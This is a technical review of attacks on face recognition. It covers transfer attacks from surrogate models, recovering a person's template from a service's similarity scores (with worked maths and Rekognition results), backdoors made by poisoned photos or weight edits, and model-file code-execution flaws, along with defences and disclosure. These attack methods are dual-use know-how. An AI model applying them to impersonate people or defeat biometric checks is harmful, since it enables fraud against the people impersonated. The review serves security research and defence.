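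Architecture made less difference than the amount of training data. With equal amounts of data, impersonation pictures made on 101-layer networks worked on another such network in 24.6% of cases and on a VGG network in 20.3%. FaceSec found that architecture mattered far more than training photos, but it varied which photos the attacker had, not how many. Tang and colleagues trained each model on separate photos, and the small difference they found between architectures supports the suspicion that shared starting weights explain much of FaceSec's result.

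To make up for having fewer photos, they used a regularity they had noticed in well-trained networks. Suppose x is a blend of two people's photos, a and b, in which b has the share λ. Then

1 − cos(f(x), f(a)) ≈ λ

so the embedding moves away from a's at a nearly constant rate as the picture changes into b. The more photos a network had seen in training, the more closely it followed this rule. The researchers blended photos of the attacker and the victim and trained the surrogates further until they followed the rule for those two people. The surrogates then behaved more like a better-trained model where it mattered, even if they were no better at recognising anyone else. In the laboratory, this raised impersonation from 17.5% to 49.8%.

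On SenseTime's product, it raised the success rate of dodging from 70% to 89% and of impersonation from 11% to 62%. The researchers tested 100 photos for dodging and 100 pairs of photos for impersonation, but these came from only ten people and ten pairs of people. If one pair looks alike, all ten of its attempts become easier. The paper gives no match threshold or false match rate (FMR) for the product. The increase in impersonation is still too large to dismiss, because the researchers ran both versions of the attack on the same product.

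The method also worked in 69% to 85% of impersonation attempts on three online services, including Face++. Tang and colleagues compare this with about 20% for the ordinary attack, but that figure seems to come from tests on their laboratory models rather than on the services.

The attack was expensive because training the surrogates took 2,500 hours on a server with eight graphics cards, which the researchers estimated would cost about $10,000 on a rented cloud service. Everyone impersonated in the tests had at least 100 photos in the collection, more than an attacker could find for many private individuals. The researchers submitted digital pictures. They reported their findings to SenseTime. The product is now many years old, so its error rates are weak evidence of current ones.

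### Different models, similar geometry

Later research explains why one model can substitute for another so well. The raw embeddings of two models look unrelated because each model learns its own set of axes. In *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks*, Rubab, Tong and Ross (2026) matched ArcFace embeddings of LFW photos to the most similar AdaFace embeddings, which belonged to the right person in 0.20% of cases. They then used 70% of the people to find the single rotation that best aligned ArcFace's space with AdaFace's. For the remaining 30%, this rotation raised the rate to 99.62%.

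A rotation doesn't change the angle between any two embeddings. If a rotation is enough to align two models' embeddings, the models must already assign roughly the same similarity to any two faces and differ mainly in the orientation of their axes.

The 99.62% probably overstates how well the method works. Going by the paper's definition of the search, the AdaFace embeddings seem to include one made from the same photo the researchers were looking up, and finding the same photo is easier than finding another photo of the same person. In a more demanding verification test, at an FMR of 1%, the rotated embeddings matched for 96.7% of genuine pairs on LFW and 68.4% on CFP, another collection of celebrity photos. The match between the two models is therefore close but not exact.

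The agreement extends beyond similar networks. A rotation between the embeddings of AdaFace and a vision transformer trained on different photos gave 98.84% on LFW. The figure was 87.16% for CLIP and ALIGN, two general image models not trained specifically to recognise faces. *Canonical Face Embeddings* (2021) had reached a similar conclusion with older networks, describing their embeddings as linear transformations of a single space.

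If thieves steal a company's templates, retraining the model and issuing new templates may not make the stolen ones useless. Rubab and colleagues point out that someone who can run the same photos through both models could estimate the rotation that maps the old model's templates onto the new model's, and then match the stolen templates to the new ones.

### Locating a face from its scores

Outsiders usually can't see a commercial service's embeddings, so they can't compute a rotation. But some services return a similarity score, which doesn't change when the space is rotated. *Breaking High Confidence* (Kim, Paik and colleagues, Hanyang University, Seoul, August 2026) relies on this property. It uses such scores to work out where an unknown person's template would lie in a public model's space.

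Let y be the person's embedding in the public model and xᵢ the public model's embedding of a face the attacker already has, both scaled to length 1. If the closed service compares that face with the person's template, its similarity score is

sᵢ = xᵢ · y + εᵢ

where εᵢ is the disagreement between the two models. The attacker knows sᵢ and xᵢ, so each score is a linear equation in the unknown coordinates of y. With enough scores and small disagreements, solving the equations gives y.

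Three scores are enough to recover an embedding in three dimensions. Anna's template from the first example was (2, 1, 2), which becomes (0.67, 0.33, 0.67) when scaled to length 1. Suppose the attacker has three faces whose embeddings are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). If the closed service agrees perfectly with the public model, it returns scores of 0.67, 0.33 and 0.67 when it compares these faces with Anna's template. These scores are the coordinates of her scaled template, so the attacker has recovered it without seeing her photo.

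The calculation still works if the models disagree somewhat. If the service returned 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6 instead, the estimate would still have a cosine similarity of 0.97 to Anna's true embedding. Missing scores reduce accuracy more. With only the first two scores, the attacker would have to guess zero for the third coordinate, and the similarity would fall to 0.75.

A real embedding has 512 coordinates, and the Hanyang researchers allowed themselves 100 scores per person. If the known faces pointed in 100 random directions at right angles, the best estimate would typically have a similarity of about

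√(100/512) = 0.44

to the true embedding. That is well above the threshold of 0.28 that RobFR used for the public ArcFace model, but too low for a strict matcher. The same formula suggests that about 40 scores would be enough at a threshold of 0.28 and about 150 at 0.54.

### Three sources of error

An attack that members of the group published in 2024 used this idea, but it rarely worked at strict thresholds. Changjin Kim and colleagues traced its failures to three errors. First, the public model and the target disagree about some similarities. A commercial service adds to this error because it returns a confidence score that the attacker must convert to a cosine similarity. Second, there are too few scores to determine every coordinate of the embedding. Third, the attacker must turn the estimated embedding into a picture, and the picture's embedding won't exactly match the estimate. The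 distance between the person's embedding and that of the finished picture is at most the sum of the three errors.

The researchers used LFW to remove the errors one at a time and measure the similarity between the person and the result. The target was KPRPE, a public vision transformer, except in tests that required perfect agreement, where it was the attacker's own model. The match threshold was about 0.52 for a false match rate (FMR) of one in a million.

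| Remaining errors | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| All three | 0.33 |
| Too few scores, imperfect picture | 0.46 |
| Too few scores | 0.53 |
| Too few scores, but along the best directions | 0.64 |

With all three errors, about 0.2% of attempts passed the threshold. In the last row, which uses the 100 directions in which faces vary most, more than 97% passed. The value in the third row is higher than the 0.44 expected for random directions because faces vary much more in some directions than in others. This uneven distribution also made master faces possible.

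The new attack reduces each error by using faces that lie close to those 100 directions, correcting for some of the disagreement between the two models, and generating the picture with a better network.

### Rebuilding a face from an embedding

The network that makes the picture, called an inverse model, takes an embedding and produces a face, the reverse of what a matcher does. It is trained on ordinary photos and their embeddings to produce pictures that resemble the original photo and have nearly the same embedding.

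*On the Reconstruction of Face Images from Deep Face Templates* (2017) introduced NbNet, the inverse model that the Hanyang design builds on, and tested the rebuilt faces against FaceNet. That attack starts from a template, such as one from a stolen database. *Darker than Black-Box* (2021) showed that an attacker could recover recognisable faces from similarity scores alone, though according to Changjin Kim and colleagues this takes 50,000 queries per face.

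*Face Reconstruction from Face Embeddings using Adapter to a Face Foundation Model* (2024) found that faces rebuilt from an embedding also work on matchers other than the one that produced it, and that more accurate matchers were more vulnerable. Shared geometry between the models' embeddings would explain both findings, since an accurate model preserves more of what distinguishes one person from another, and other accurate models respond to the same information.

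A rebuilt face can match a person without looking like them. The Hanyang pictures are only 128 pixels wide and barely resemble their targets, yet some scored higher than a second genuine photo of the same person. This is possible because the attack is designed to match an embedding, and many different pictures can have nearly the same one. An automatic check wouldn't detect the difference between the two faces, though an officer comparing them would probably notice it at once. Because the pictures look so little like their targets, this version of the attack also reveals less about a stranger's appearance than the 2021 version did.

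### Results on Rekognition and public models

The researchers used InsightFace's public ArcFace model as their surrogate and tested the attack on Amazon Rekognition. Amazon sets the default threshold at a confidence score of 80 but recommends at least 99 for police work. The table shows success rates on LFW with 100 scores per person.

| Version of the attack | Threshold 80 | Threshold 90 | Threshold 99 |
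|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 method, tested again | 21.13% | 9.27% | 0.33% |
| Better directions and correction | 99.67% | 98.20% | 56.10% |
| New inverse model as well | 99.90% | 99.83% | 92.80% |

The rates at threshold 99 were similar on two other collections, 95.24% on CFP and 96.87% on AgeDB, which has photos of people at different ages. The researchers also trained the inverse model five times from different random starting points, and the success rate on LFW stayed above 90% each time, so the 92.80% was not due to chance in a single training run.

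For public models, the table compares the attack with genuine pairs of photos at a threshold where the estimated false match rate (FMR) is one in a million.

| Matcher | Genuine pairs accepted, LFW | Attack, LFW | Genuine pairs accepted, AgeDB | Attack, AgeDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace, the surrogate itself | 94.47% | 76.83% | 34.23% | 87.03% |
| KPRPE | 95.43% | 32.63% | 32.03% | 50.33% |
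| TopoFR | 97.23% | 89.27% | 58.57% | 93.47% |

A fourth matcher, SphereFace-R, accepted about 85% of the attacks on LFW. Acceptance rates for models other than the surrogate ranged from 32.63% to 89.27%. An earlier passage in the paper gives 20% for what appears to be the same test on KPRPE.

On AgeDB, all three matchers in the table accepted the artificial faces more often than real photos of the right person. The comparison is uneven because the attack targets one stored photo and the researchers compared the result with that same photo, while a genuine user supplies a different photo, perhaps taken decades later. Few operators could use such a threshold for people whose stored photos are old, because it accepts so few genuine pairs.

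KPRPE's threshold for an FMR of one in a million is doubtful. The threshold rises by about 0.05 each time the FMR falls by a factor of ten, reaching 0.30 at one in 100,000, but then jumps to 0.52 at one in a million. The researchers estimated it from samples of 4,096 people, which each contain about 8.4 million pairs, so it depends on only the eight or so most similar pairs. If the collection lists a few people under two names, those pairs would push the threshold far too high. At a threshold of 0.30, the attack on KPRPE succeeded in 99.63% of cases, so the true rate at one in a million could be much higher than 32.63%. The researchers also consider their thresholds conservative.

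It is unclear whether Rekognition is easier to fool than KPRPE, because the paper doesn't give the false match rate at Rekognition's confidence threshold of 99. That threshold may be looser than the ones used for the public models.

The differences between the public models are also hard to explain. TopoFR and SphereFace-R accepted more attacks than the surrogate, even though the attacker had the surrogate's weights. The researchers attribute this to the two models' embeddings, which lie closer to the 100 chosen directions. Both models also share the surrogate's architecture and were trained on photos from the same family of collections. KPRPE, which differs in both respects, resisted the attacks best.

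### The access this attack needs

The attacker has to submit pictures to a system that holds the victim's template and receive a numerical score for each one. The count of 100 includes only these comparisons, not the several thousand preparatory ones, which don't involve the victim and can be reused for later targets.

Many systems wouldn't give a stranger the match scores this attack needs. If a bank's app sends a selfie to a face recognition service, the score normally goes to the bank, and the customer learns only whether the login worked. The bank might also lock the account after a few failures. In the experiment, the researchers supplied both pictures in each comparison, including the victim's photo. A real attacker who had that photo could submit it directly instead of rebuilding the face. The attack is useful mainly to someone who can get scores for a stored template but can't get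 the photo it was made from, such as an insider or a user of a badly designed app.

The tests also had no liveness detection, because the researchers sent image files straight to the service. Changjin Kim and colleagues acknowledge this and note that printing could damage the images. They argue that the weakness lies in the matcher and that an attacker could combine their method with an existing way of fooling the camera. This is plausible, since matchers readily accept good prints, but they didn't test it. The result shows that a strict threshold doesn't protect a matcher whose scores are visible, but it doesn't measure how likely an attacker is to break into an account.

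### A different face that still matches

*Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (Kim, Paik and colleagues, 2025), an earlier Hanyang study, used scores for another purpose, to generate faces that look like someone else, for example a person of another gender, but still match the attacker. "Non-adaptive" means the attacker chooses all the comparison pictures beforehand and doesn't adjust them in response to earlier scores.

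The method relies on the observation that the embeddings of people who share a visible attribute include a lower-dimensional part of the sphere where almost every point corresponds to a face with that attribute. It finds the point there closest to the attacker's embedding. If that part has 100 of the 512 dimensions, the same square-root formula gives a typical similarity of 0.44 between the two, and many matchers accept anything above about 0.34. A man's embedding can therefore match a point that corresponds to a woman's face, and an inverse model turns that point into a picture.

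An attempt counted as successful only if Rekognition accepted the match and its own classifier assigned the intended attribute to the new face. The table gives results for one of the two inverse models on LFW and on FairFace, which has a more even mix of ethnic groups.

| Collection and intended attribute | No scores, threshold 80 | 100 scores, threshold 80 | 100 scores, threshold 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
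| LFW, male | 47.96% | 91.45% | 5.95% |
| LFW, female | 23.80% | 86.46% | 4.51% |
| FairFace, male | 0.01% | 93.87% | 13.70% |
| FairFace, female | 0% | 91.00% | 12.33% |

The "over 93%" in the paper's abstract is the best of these results. The second inverse model produced more detailed faces but succeeded in only 67% to 84% of cases at the default threshold. On a third collection, CelebA-HQ, the success rate at the strict threshold ranged from 8.6% to 41.0%, depending on the attribute.

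Sunpill Kim and colleagues write that their method "eliminates the need for relying on transferability and open-source surrogate models". The claim about surrogate models is misleading. Their algorithm requires a face recognition model on the attacker's own machine, and for the Rekognition tests they used InsightFace's public ArcFace model. One of the two inverse models was also a public download. The attack doesn't depend on a finished picture transferring to the service, because the attacker uses the service's scores to shape the picture.

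A public model may achieve little without the target's scores. LFW consists largely of white celebrities, as do the photos used to train many public models. On FairFace, where most faces are non-white, the public model produced almost no successful faces until the researchers added Rekognition's scores. They suggest that two models' results differ more for people who are rare in the training photos. The scores supply information about how Rekognition arranges those faces.

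In this study, the researchers also tested the attack on three dating apps, including Bumble and Badoo, which are publicly known to use Rekognition. They uploaded false profile pictures made from their own selfies and then completed the apps' live face checks themselves. The false profiles received verification badges. The researchers don't give the number of attempts in their main account, so the test shows that the attack is possible but not how often it works.

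Liveness detection couldn't have helped here, because a real person was in front of the camera. The false picture was already on the profile, just as a morphed passport photo is already in the passport. Attackers also avoid the access problem of the 2026 attack, because those who want to match their own face already have all the photos they need. They can get scores as ordinary customers of the face recognition service, without learning anything from the app.

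### Hiding scores and changing the geometry

The obvious defence against both attacks is to return only "match" or "no match". Without scores, the 2026 method has no equations to solve. The table above gives a rough idea of the effect on the 2025 method, which would fall from about 91% to 48% on LFW men and from about 94% to almost nothing on FairFace men. However, neither study tested whether an attacker could recover similar information from many yes-or-no answers.

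Whether hiding the scores stops the 2026 attack depends on who hides them. A bank can block the attack from outside by keeping the scores from its customers, but it can't block an employee who sees the face recognition service's raw responses. A dating app gains nothing by hiding its scores if anyone can get the same ones by opening an account with the service it uses. That service can't easily hide them from everyone, because businesses need the scores to choose a match threshold.

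Sunpill Kim and colleagues warn that returning only decisions, without scores, may conflict with European rules on explaining automated decisions. They cite no provision that requires a numerical score, and a company could explain a rejection without giving a score to everyone who submits a picture.

Services could compromise by returning less precise scores. *Vulnerability of Face Recognition Systems Against Composite Face Reconstruction Attack* (2020) found that rounding the scores didn't stop an attack that gradually evolved a face towards the target. The 2025 paper suggests adding random noise, but notes that this could also make the matcher less accurate. Services can look for attackers who adjust each picture in response to the last score, but this wouldn't detect an attack that uses a fixed set of pictures. A service might detect that kind of attack by noticing the same unusual faces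 arriving for one account after another, though neither Hanyang paper tests this.

The other approach is to change the matcher so that public models no longer predict its similarities well. Changjin Kim and colleagues tested two such matchers at a false match rate (FMR) of one in a million. Both matchers have the same 100-layer architecture as TopoFR and SphereFace-R.

| Target | Attack success |
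|---|---|
| TopoFR, no defence | 89.27% |
| SphereFace-R, no defence | 84.93% |
| Trained to spread faces evenly | 41.33% |
| Trained for a stricter threshold | 0.13% |

Spreading faces evenly makes any 100 directions less informative, so the attacker's estimate is worse. The same measure should help against master faces.

The second matcher, a prototype from the 2025 study, was trained from the start to separate people at a higher threshold, because raising the threshold on a finished model would reject too many genuine users. Its similarity scores differ more from those of public models, and the attack almost always failed against it.

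An attack success rate of 0.13% is impressively low, but the 2026 paper doesn't report how often the prototype rejects genuine users. As in the morph tests, part of the apparent security could come from such rejections. The attacker also used the same ArcFace surrogate throughout. Someone who knew about the defence could train a surrogate in the same way as the prototype, and its geometry might again resemble the target's.

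### Would withholding public models help?

SenseTime kept the weights of its product secret, as Amazon did with Rekognition, but the attacks succeeded against both. If accurate models represent faces in similar ways, an attacker can use another developer's public model to learn much of what a company hoped to hide.

If developers stopped releasing models, they would deter attackers with little money or skill, but they might not prevent these attacks altogether. Both Hanyang studies were cheaper and easier because the researchers could download InsightFace's model. Tang and colleagues, however, trained their own surrogates for about $10,000 in 2018, using public photos. Withholding one model also achieves little while other accurate ones remain available, and developers can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

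Secrecy may matter more for a matcher with a deliberately unusual geometry. The prototype resisted the attack because the public surrogate approximated it poorly. If its developers published the weights, attackers could use the prototype itself as the surrogate, which would remove that protection. The strict threshold and the limit of 100 scores might still protect it somewhat, but no one has measured how much.

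## Altered weights and software flaws in downloaded models

The attacks described so far fool models that work as their makers intended. Somebody may also have altered a model's weights before a user downloads it. A backdoor is a hidden change that leaves a model accurate for nearly everyone but makes it fail for people or pictures the attacker chose. Ordinary accuracy tests rarely reveal a backdoor because they don't include those people or pictures.

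### Poisoned training photos

Most published backdoors come from poisoned training data. The attacker adds a trigger, such as a particular pair of glasses, to some training photos and labels them with another person's name. The model then learns to connect the trigger with that name. In an example in *From Detection to Correction* (2025), the trigger is subtle make-up, added to photos of James Bond that the attacker labels as Donald Trump.

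A matcher has to compare people who weren't in its training data, so a useful trigger must also work on them. In *SoK*, Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025) trained such triggers into five networks that use margin losses. The altered matchers gave similar embeddings to everyone who wore the trigger. To exploit this, an insider enrolls while wearing it, and the attacker later wears it to log in as the insider. With relabelled training photos, this worked in close to 100% of digital comparisons. Backdoors meant to match people who had enrolled normally, much like a master face, succeeded in at most 15.2%.

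On one network, the attack worked when 0.05% of the training photos contained the trigger but failed at 0.01%. The network was trained on batches of 1,024 photos, so the trigger appeared about once every two batches in the first case and once every ten in the second. Le Roux and colleagues suggest that the network forgot the trigger between appearances in the second case. They recommend large training sets with a limit on the number of photos per person.

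*Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (2024) calls backdoor attacks that need poisoned data "far from feasible", because attackers often know little about the system and can't change its training data. This objection is good when a company trains on its own photos, but weaker for public models trained on photos from the web. It doesn't apply to an attacker who alters a finished model.

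### Removing one direction

Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir (2023), in *Facial Misrecognition Systems*, added backdoors to trained models without retraining them. They changed only the last layer, which produces the embedding, and needed only some photos of the people they had chosen. The backdoors need no trigger. One kind stops the model from matching two ordinary photos of the same chosen person, and the other makes it accept two chosen people as each other.

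Both work by removing one direction from the embedding space. In the earlier three-number example, Anna's photos had the embeddings (2, 1, 2) and (1, 2, 2), with a similarity of 0.89. Their average points in the direction (3, 3, 4), and each embedding's component in that direction is (1.5, 1.5, 2). Subtracting this component leaves (0.5, −0.5, 0) and (−0.5, 0.5, 0), which point in opposite directions, so the similarity falls to −1.

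Anna's photos matched because their embeddings had a large part in common. Removing that part leaves only the small differences between the photos, and cosine similarity depends on the direction of those differences, not their size. In a real model with hundreds of dimensions, the directions are almost random, so the remaining vectors for most pairs of photos are nearly at right angles.

Merging removes the direction that separates two people's embeddings. Anna's embedding is (2, 1, 2) and Berta's is (2, −2, 1), so that direction is their difference, (0, 3, 1). Removing it turns both embeddings into (2, −0.5, 1.5) and raises their similarity from 0.44 to 1.

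Losing one of three dimensions would ruin the model for everybody, but FaceNet's embeddings have 512. If two embeddings have a similarity of s and contain the same amount of the removed direction, their new similarity s′ follows from

1 − s′ = (1 − s) / cos²φ

where φ is the angle between each embedding and the part of the space that remains. For an unrelated person, cos²φ is on average 511/512, so 1 − s grows by only about 0.2%. For two merged people whose embeddings were at right angles, φ is about 45° and 1 − s doubles. Two photos of Anna with a similarity of 0.8 would then fall to 0.6. Merging therefore also scatters each person's own photos, and Zehavi and colleagues added a second adjustment to bring them closer together again.

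They tested both backdoors on a public re-implementation of FaceNet with two sets of weights. Each result in the table comes from 100 attacks on randomly chosen people or pairs. SLLFW is a version of LFW made harder by using photos of different people who look alike.

| Training photos | Test | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy after splitting | Splitting success | Accuracy after merging | Merging success |
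|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace2 | LFW | 99.35% | 99.32% | 97.41% | 99.30% | 94.82% |
| CASIA-WebFace | LFW | 98.30% | 98.33% | 97.67% | 98.33% | 89.73% |
| VGGFace2 | SLLFW | 94.85% | 94.69% | 99.48% | 94.66% | 77.48% |
| CASIA-WebFace | SLLFW | 92.75% | 92.68% | 99.53% | 92.74% | 67.52% |

Merging did much worse on SLLFW because telling look-alikes apart requires a stricter match threshold. The stricter threshold also made splitting slightly easier. A strict threshold at a border gate would probably give some protection against merging but none against splitting.

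Two people can be merged even if they look very different. Merging Morgan Freeman with Scarlett Johansson succeeded in 98.47% of comparisons, and three other pairs of dissimilar celebrities gave similar results.

A fall in accuracy from 99.35% to 99.32% is about two extra errors in 6,000 comparisons, which nobody would notice. Splitting ten people in the same model reduced accuracy to 98.87%, or about 29 extra errors, and each split succeeded in at least 96% of comparisons. Someone who knew the original model's score might notice that drop but could easily attribute it to retraining.

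Zehavi and colleagues describe an attacker who downloads a public model, alters it and uploads it again as an improved version. Checking that the file is identical to the maker's original wouldn't help, because an improved version is supposed to be different. A missing direction leaves a trace in the last layer, but the researchers describe a way to hide it. A user who has the original model could compare the two last layers. Ordinary retraining would usually change that layer in many directions, so a change in only one or two should look suspicious.

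### Comparing two models

Unnervik, Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues (2024), in *Model Pairing Using Embedding Translation for Backdoor Attack Detection*, look for backdoors by running two different models on every photo. As the research on shared geometry showed, a simple linear formula can translate one model's embeddings into the other's space. If e is a photo's embedding in the first model, its translation is

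We + c

where the matrix W and the list of numbers c come from a short training run on unlabelled photos. The researchers needed only about 13,000 photos and a few seconds on an ordinary graphics card. For a normal photo, the translated embedding should closely resemble the one from the second model. If a trigger makes one model see the victim while the other still sees the impostor, the similarity drops and the system raises an alarm.

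The researchers trained backdoors into FaceNet that made a specific impostor match a specific victim. The trigger was either a large checkerboard on the cheek or a small square in the middle of the face. They paired these models with an unmodified download of buffalo_s. Each column of the table gives the share of trigger photos that the pair missed at a different rate of false alarms on ordinary photos.

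| Trigger | Translated model | Missed at 0.1% false alarms | At 1% | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | InsightFace | 75.60% | 36.63% | 1.93% |
| Large | FaceNet | 91.25% | 49.30% | 12.78% |
| Small | InsightFace | 80.03% | 33.16% | 4.88% |
| Small | FaceNet | 77.17% | 32.38% | 6.55% |

The method catches most triggers only if the operator accepts false alarms on 5% of photos without a trigger. At a 1% false alarm rate, it misses between a third and a half of the triggers.

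Even the 5% column may be too favourable. At that setting, pairs of clean models, which have no backdoor, also raised an alarm for 13% to 31% of the trigger photos. The clean models may have disagreed because the trigger hides part of the face, or because the trigger photos came from a different collection than the photos used to set the alarm level.

Pairing a clean FaceNet model with one containing the large trigger's backdoor worked much better, and these pairs missed less than 2% of the trigger photos at a 1% false alarm rate. But a user who already had a clean FaceNet model could use it on its own.

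The method can raise an alarm without a model known to be clean, although Le Roux and colleagues write that it needs at least one. When the two FaceNet models had different backdoors, the pair missed only 2% to 4% of trigger photos at the 5% setting. A trusted model is necessary only to work out which of the two is bad. An attacker could avoid detection by planting the same backdoor in both, which would be difficult if they came from unrelated developers.

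Unnervik and colleagues didn't test models with edited weights. A split person's embedding loses its main direction, so the two models' outputs should differ for nearly every photo of that person. Merging is probably harder to detect. The formula for morphs gives a merged embedding a similarity of about 0.71 to its original position, and the outputs of two unedited models might differ that much for a poor photo. In both cases, comparing the models could reveal the edit only when one of the chosen people appeared.

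*Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (Raj, Pal and Arora, 2025) describes a method that searches a suspect network for its backdoor trigger. The method's top five guesses included the correct trigger, such as green sunglasses or a red hat, 74% of the time, compared with 56% for a brute-force search. It can't find backdoors that have no trigger.

### Backdoors in a complete system

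An attacker could also put a backdoor in the face detector or the liveness check. *Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Face Detection* (2025) introduced one that makes a detector misplace the eyes, nose and mouth, so the face is tilted after alignment. *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* (2025) described one that is planted through poisoned photos with no visible alteration and lets certain fake faces pass a liveness check.

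Le Roux and colleagues built 20 complete systems and put a backdoor in one part at a time. They measured the result with a survival rate:

survival rate = faces found × faces passed as live × different wearers matched

The table gives results for one of the systems. "Stripes" means a faint wave pattern over the whole face. The rows for the liveness check used prints and replays, and the other rows used live faces.

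| Part with the backdoor | Trigger | Faces found | Passed as live | Different wearers matched | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matcher | Small patch | 99.0% | 20.5% | 97.8% | 19.8% |
| Matcher | Stripes | 94.2% | 79.4% | 95.3% | 71.3% |
| Liveness check | Small patch | 99.3% | 43.3% | 2.9% | 1.2% |
| Liveness check | Glasses | 97.0% | 86.6% | 62.5% | 52.5% |
| Liveness check | Stripes | 94.2% | 97.7% | 89.6% | 82.5% |
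| Detector | Small patch | 99.5% | 35.5% | 83.3% | 29.4% |
| Detector | Stripes | 97.4% | 97.6% | 98.3% | 93.4% |

Testing one part of a system alone can greatly overstate the danger of a backdoor. When tested alone, the liveness check with the small-patch backdoor accepted 99.9% of fake faces that had the patch. In the full system it accepted 43.3%, and a matcher without a backdoor then rejected nearly all of the false matches. When the backdoor was in the matcher instead, a liveness check without one rejected four out of five faces with the patch.

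Le Roux and colleagues conclude that a single backdoor is enough to take over a whole system, but their results for the stripes support this less well than they seem to. When only the liveness check had a backdoor, the unaltered matcher still matched 89.6% of pairs of different people with stripes on their faces. Adding a backdoor to the matcher raised this to only 95.3%, so most of the false matches come from covering both faces with the same pattern. The small patch is better evidence of a backdoor's effect, since the unaltered matcher accepted 2.9% of the pairs wearing it and the backdoored one accepted 97.8%.

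An attacker with a willing insider may not need a backdoor. *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* proposed a mask pattern that makes an unaltered model match different wearers to each other. The pattern's survival rate in this system was 23.6%, slightly better than the small patch's rate with an altered matcher.

The survival rate also includes the liveness check only once, although the insider has to pass it at enrolment and the attacker at login, so it is best read as the attacker's chance of success after the insider has enrolled. There is some doubt about the exact figures, because the survival rate for a small patch rose from about 20% to 51% when an image quality check was added. An extra filter can't let more of the same pictures through, so the researchers must have changed something else between the two tests.

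They also trained a matcher to respond to a beige sticky note held in front of the camera. Ten people took part over two days. About 70% of attacks succeeded against the full system when the insider's and the attacker's photos came from the same day, but this fell to about 20% for photos from different days. An insider would normally enroll well before the attack, so the lower figure is more realistic. The trigger failed when a hand covered two of the note's edges.

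For developers who train their own matchers, Le Roux and colleagues propose removing the ten identities that the network learns fastest early in training. A trigger is easier to learn than a face, so the poisoned identity should be among those ten. The attack's success rate fell to zero on all five networks within 3,000 batches, and ordinary accuracy stayed about the same. The researchers don't report a test against an attacker who chose a trigger that is slow to learn. The defence works only during training, so it can't help someone who downloads a finished model.

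### Model files that run code

Loading a downloaded model can run an attacker's code before the model compares any faces. Some file formats store weights together with instructions for rebuilding the program's objects, and an attacker can put code in those instructions. Software that follows them without checking has a flaw known as unsafe deserialization.

Official vulnerability records list two such flaws in TFace, a public face recognition toolkit from the Chinese company Tencent. MITRE's *CVE-2025-13711* (2025) rates the first 7.8 out of 10, or high severity. According to SentinelOne's *CVE-2025-13711*, TFace loads saved model files without proper validation, and the affected code is in its modules for facial attributes and face generation. People who use only the toolkit's matcher may never run that code. MITRE's *CVE-2025-13709* (2025) covers the second flaw, which is in a function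 that restores a saved model. Cybersecurity Help's *SB2025120208* (2025) rates both flaws as high severity.

In each case the attacker has to persuade somebody to open a malicious file or page, and the attacker's code then runs with full control of the computer. An assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA in the first flaw's record listed no exploitation as of 30 December 2025. Zero Day Initiative's *Tencent TFace eval Deserialization of Untrusted Data Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) states that Tencent has issued an update. Tencent also fixed the same kind of flaw in its public face detector, FaceDetection-DSFD, according to Zero Day Initiative's *Tencent FaceDetection-DSFD resnet Deserialization of Untrusted Data Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025).

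Flaws in old software may never be fixed. DeepFaceLab, a face-swapping program unrelated to the DeepFace recognition library, has a deserialization flaw that Recorded Future's *CVE-2024-1432* (2024) lists as medium severity, with a score of 5.1. The program's maintainer had already stopped supporting the affected versions when the record appeared, and a working exploit is public.

Scanning a model file before loading it can also run code hidden in the file. HiddenLayer, which sells security for AI models, reported in December 2024 that a scanner called Watchtower did this with some files for Keras, a general machine learning library. A format that can store only numbers avoids this danger but does not protect against Zehavi and colleagues' backdoors, which consist entirely of numbers.

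### Patching and retraining

Tencent could fix TFace by changing a few files. Users who install the update keep the same weights, so their templates and match thresholds remain valid. A software patch can't remove a backdoor from the weights, because the program already runs them correctly.

If a clean original exists, the user can go back to it. Otherwise the model needs more training, which may not remove the backdoor. In *A general approach to enhance the survivability of backdoor attacks* (2024), further training on clean photos reduced the success of a simple trigger from 83% to 3%. But that network chose among 500 people with only 14 photos each, and according to the paper, such a small collection makes the network forget more easily. A matcher trained on millions of photos might keep its backdoor for longer.

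Sensitivity to small pixel changes is harder to repair because every model in RobFR had it and there is no unaffected version to restore. In RobFR's tests, adversarial training reduced this sensitivity but made the models much less accurate.

New weights also give every face a new embedding, so the operator has to recompute all the stored templates and set the match threshold again. If the operator didn't keep the photos, users may have to enroll again.

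## Publishing attacks on public models

Tencent could fix the file-loading flaws in TFace with an update, so a public notice could tell users what to install. Researchers who publish an attack on a model's weights usually can't offer an update. They also can't choose their readers, who may include companies testing their own products, impostors, and people avoiding surveillance. They still have to decide how much to release and whom to tell first.

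### Three releases

In August 2020, the security software company McAfee published a test of passport photos, *Dopple-ganging up on Facial Recognition Systems* (Chick, 2020). It describes a hypothetical attacker who is on a no-fly list and an accomplice who isn't. The accomplice applies for a passport with a generated photo. The photo looks like the accomplice to an official, but face recognition software matches it to the attacker, who can then board a plane with the accomplice's passport.

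The team trained CycleGAN, a network that learns to turn one kind of picture into another, on 1,500 video stills each of Chick and his colleague Steve. Throughout training, a face recognition model scored the generated pictures, and the team kept only those it matched to the wrong man. After a couple of hundred rounds, some of the pictures looked good enough to use as passport photos.

The experiment used a public re-implementation of FaceNet as the face recognition model and an ordinary camera in place of the airport gate. It didn't include a real passport system. The trade magazine IFSEC Insider quotes McAfee's Steve Povolny as saying the team "would have loved" access to a real target.

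In the demonstration, the model did not match Steve to a real photo of Chick but did match him to a generated one. It matched a third man, Sam, to neither. These are sensible controls, but they cover only one attacker and one accomplice. Chick gives no success rate, match threshold or false match rate (FMR). In McAfee's own tests the model was about 95% accurate, compared with the 99.63% published for FaceNet. McAfee also seems to have used the same model to guide the generator and to test the result, so the test doesn't show that the attack transfers to other matchers.

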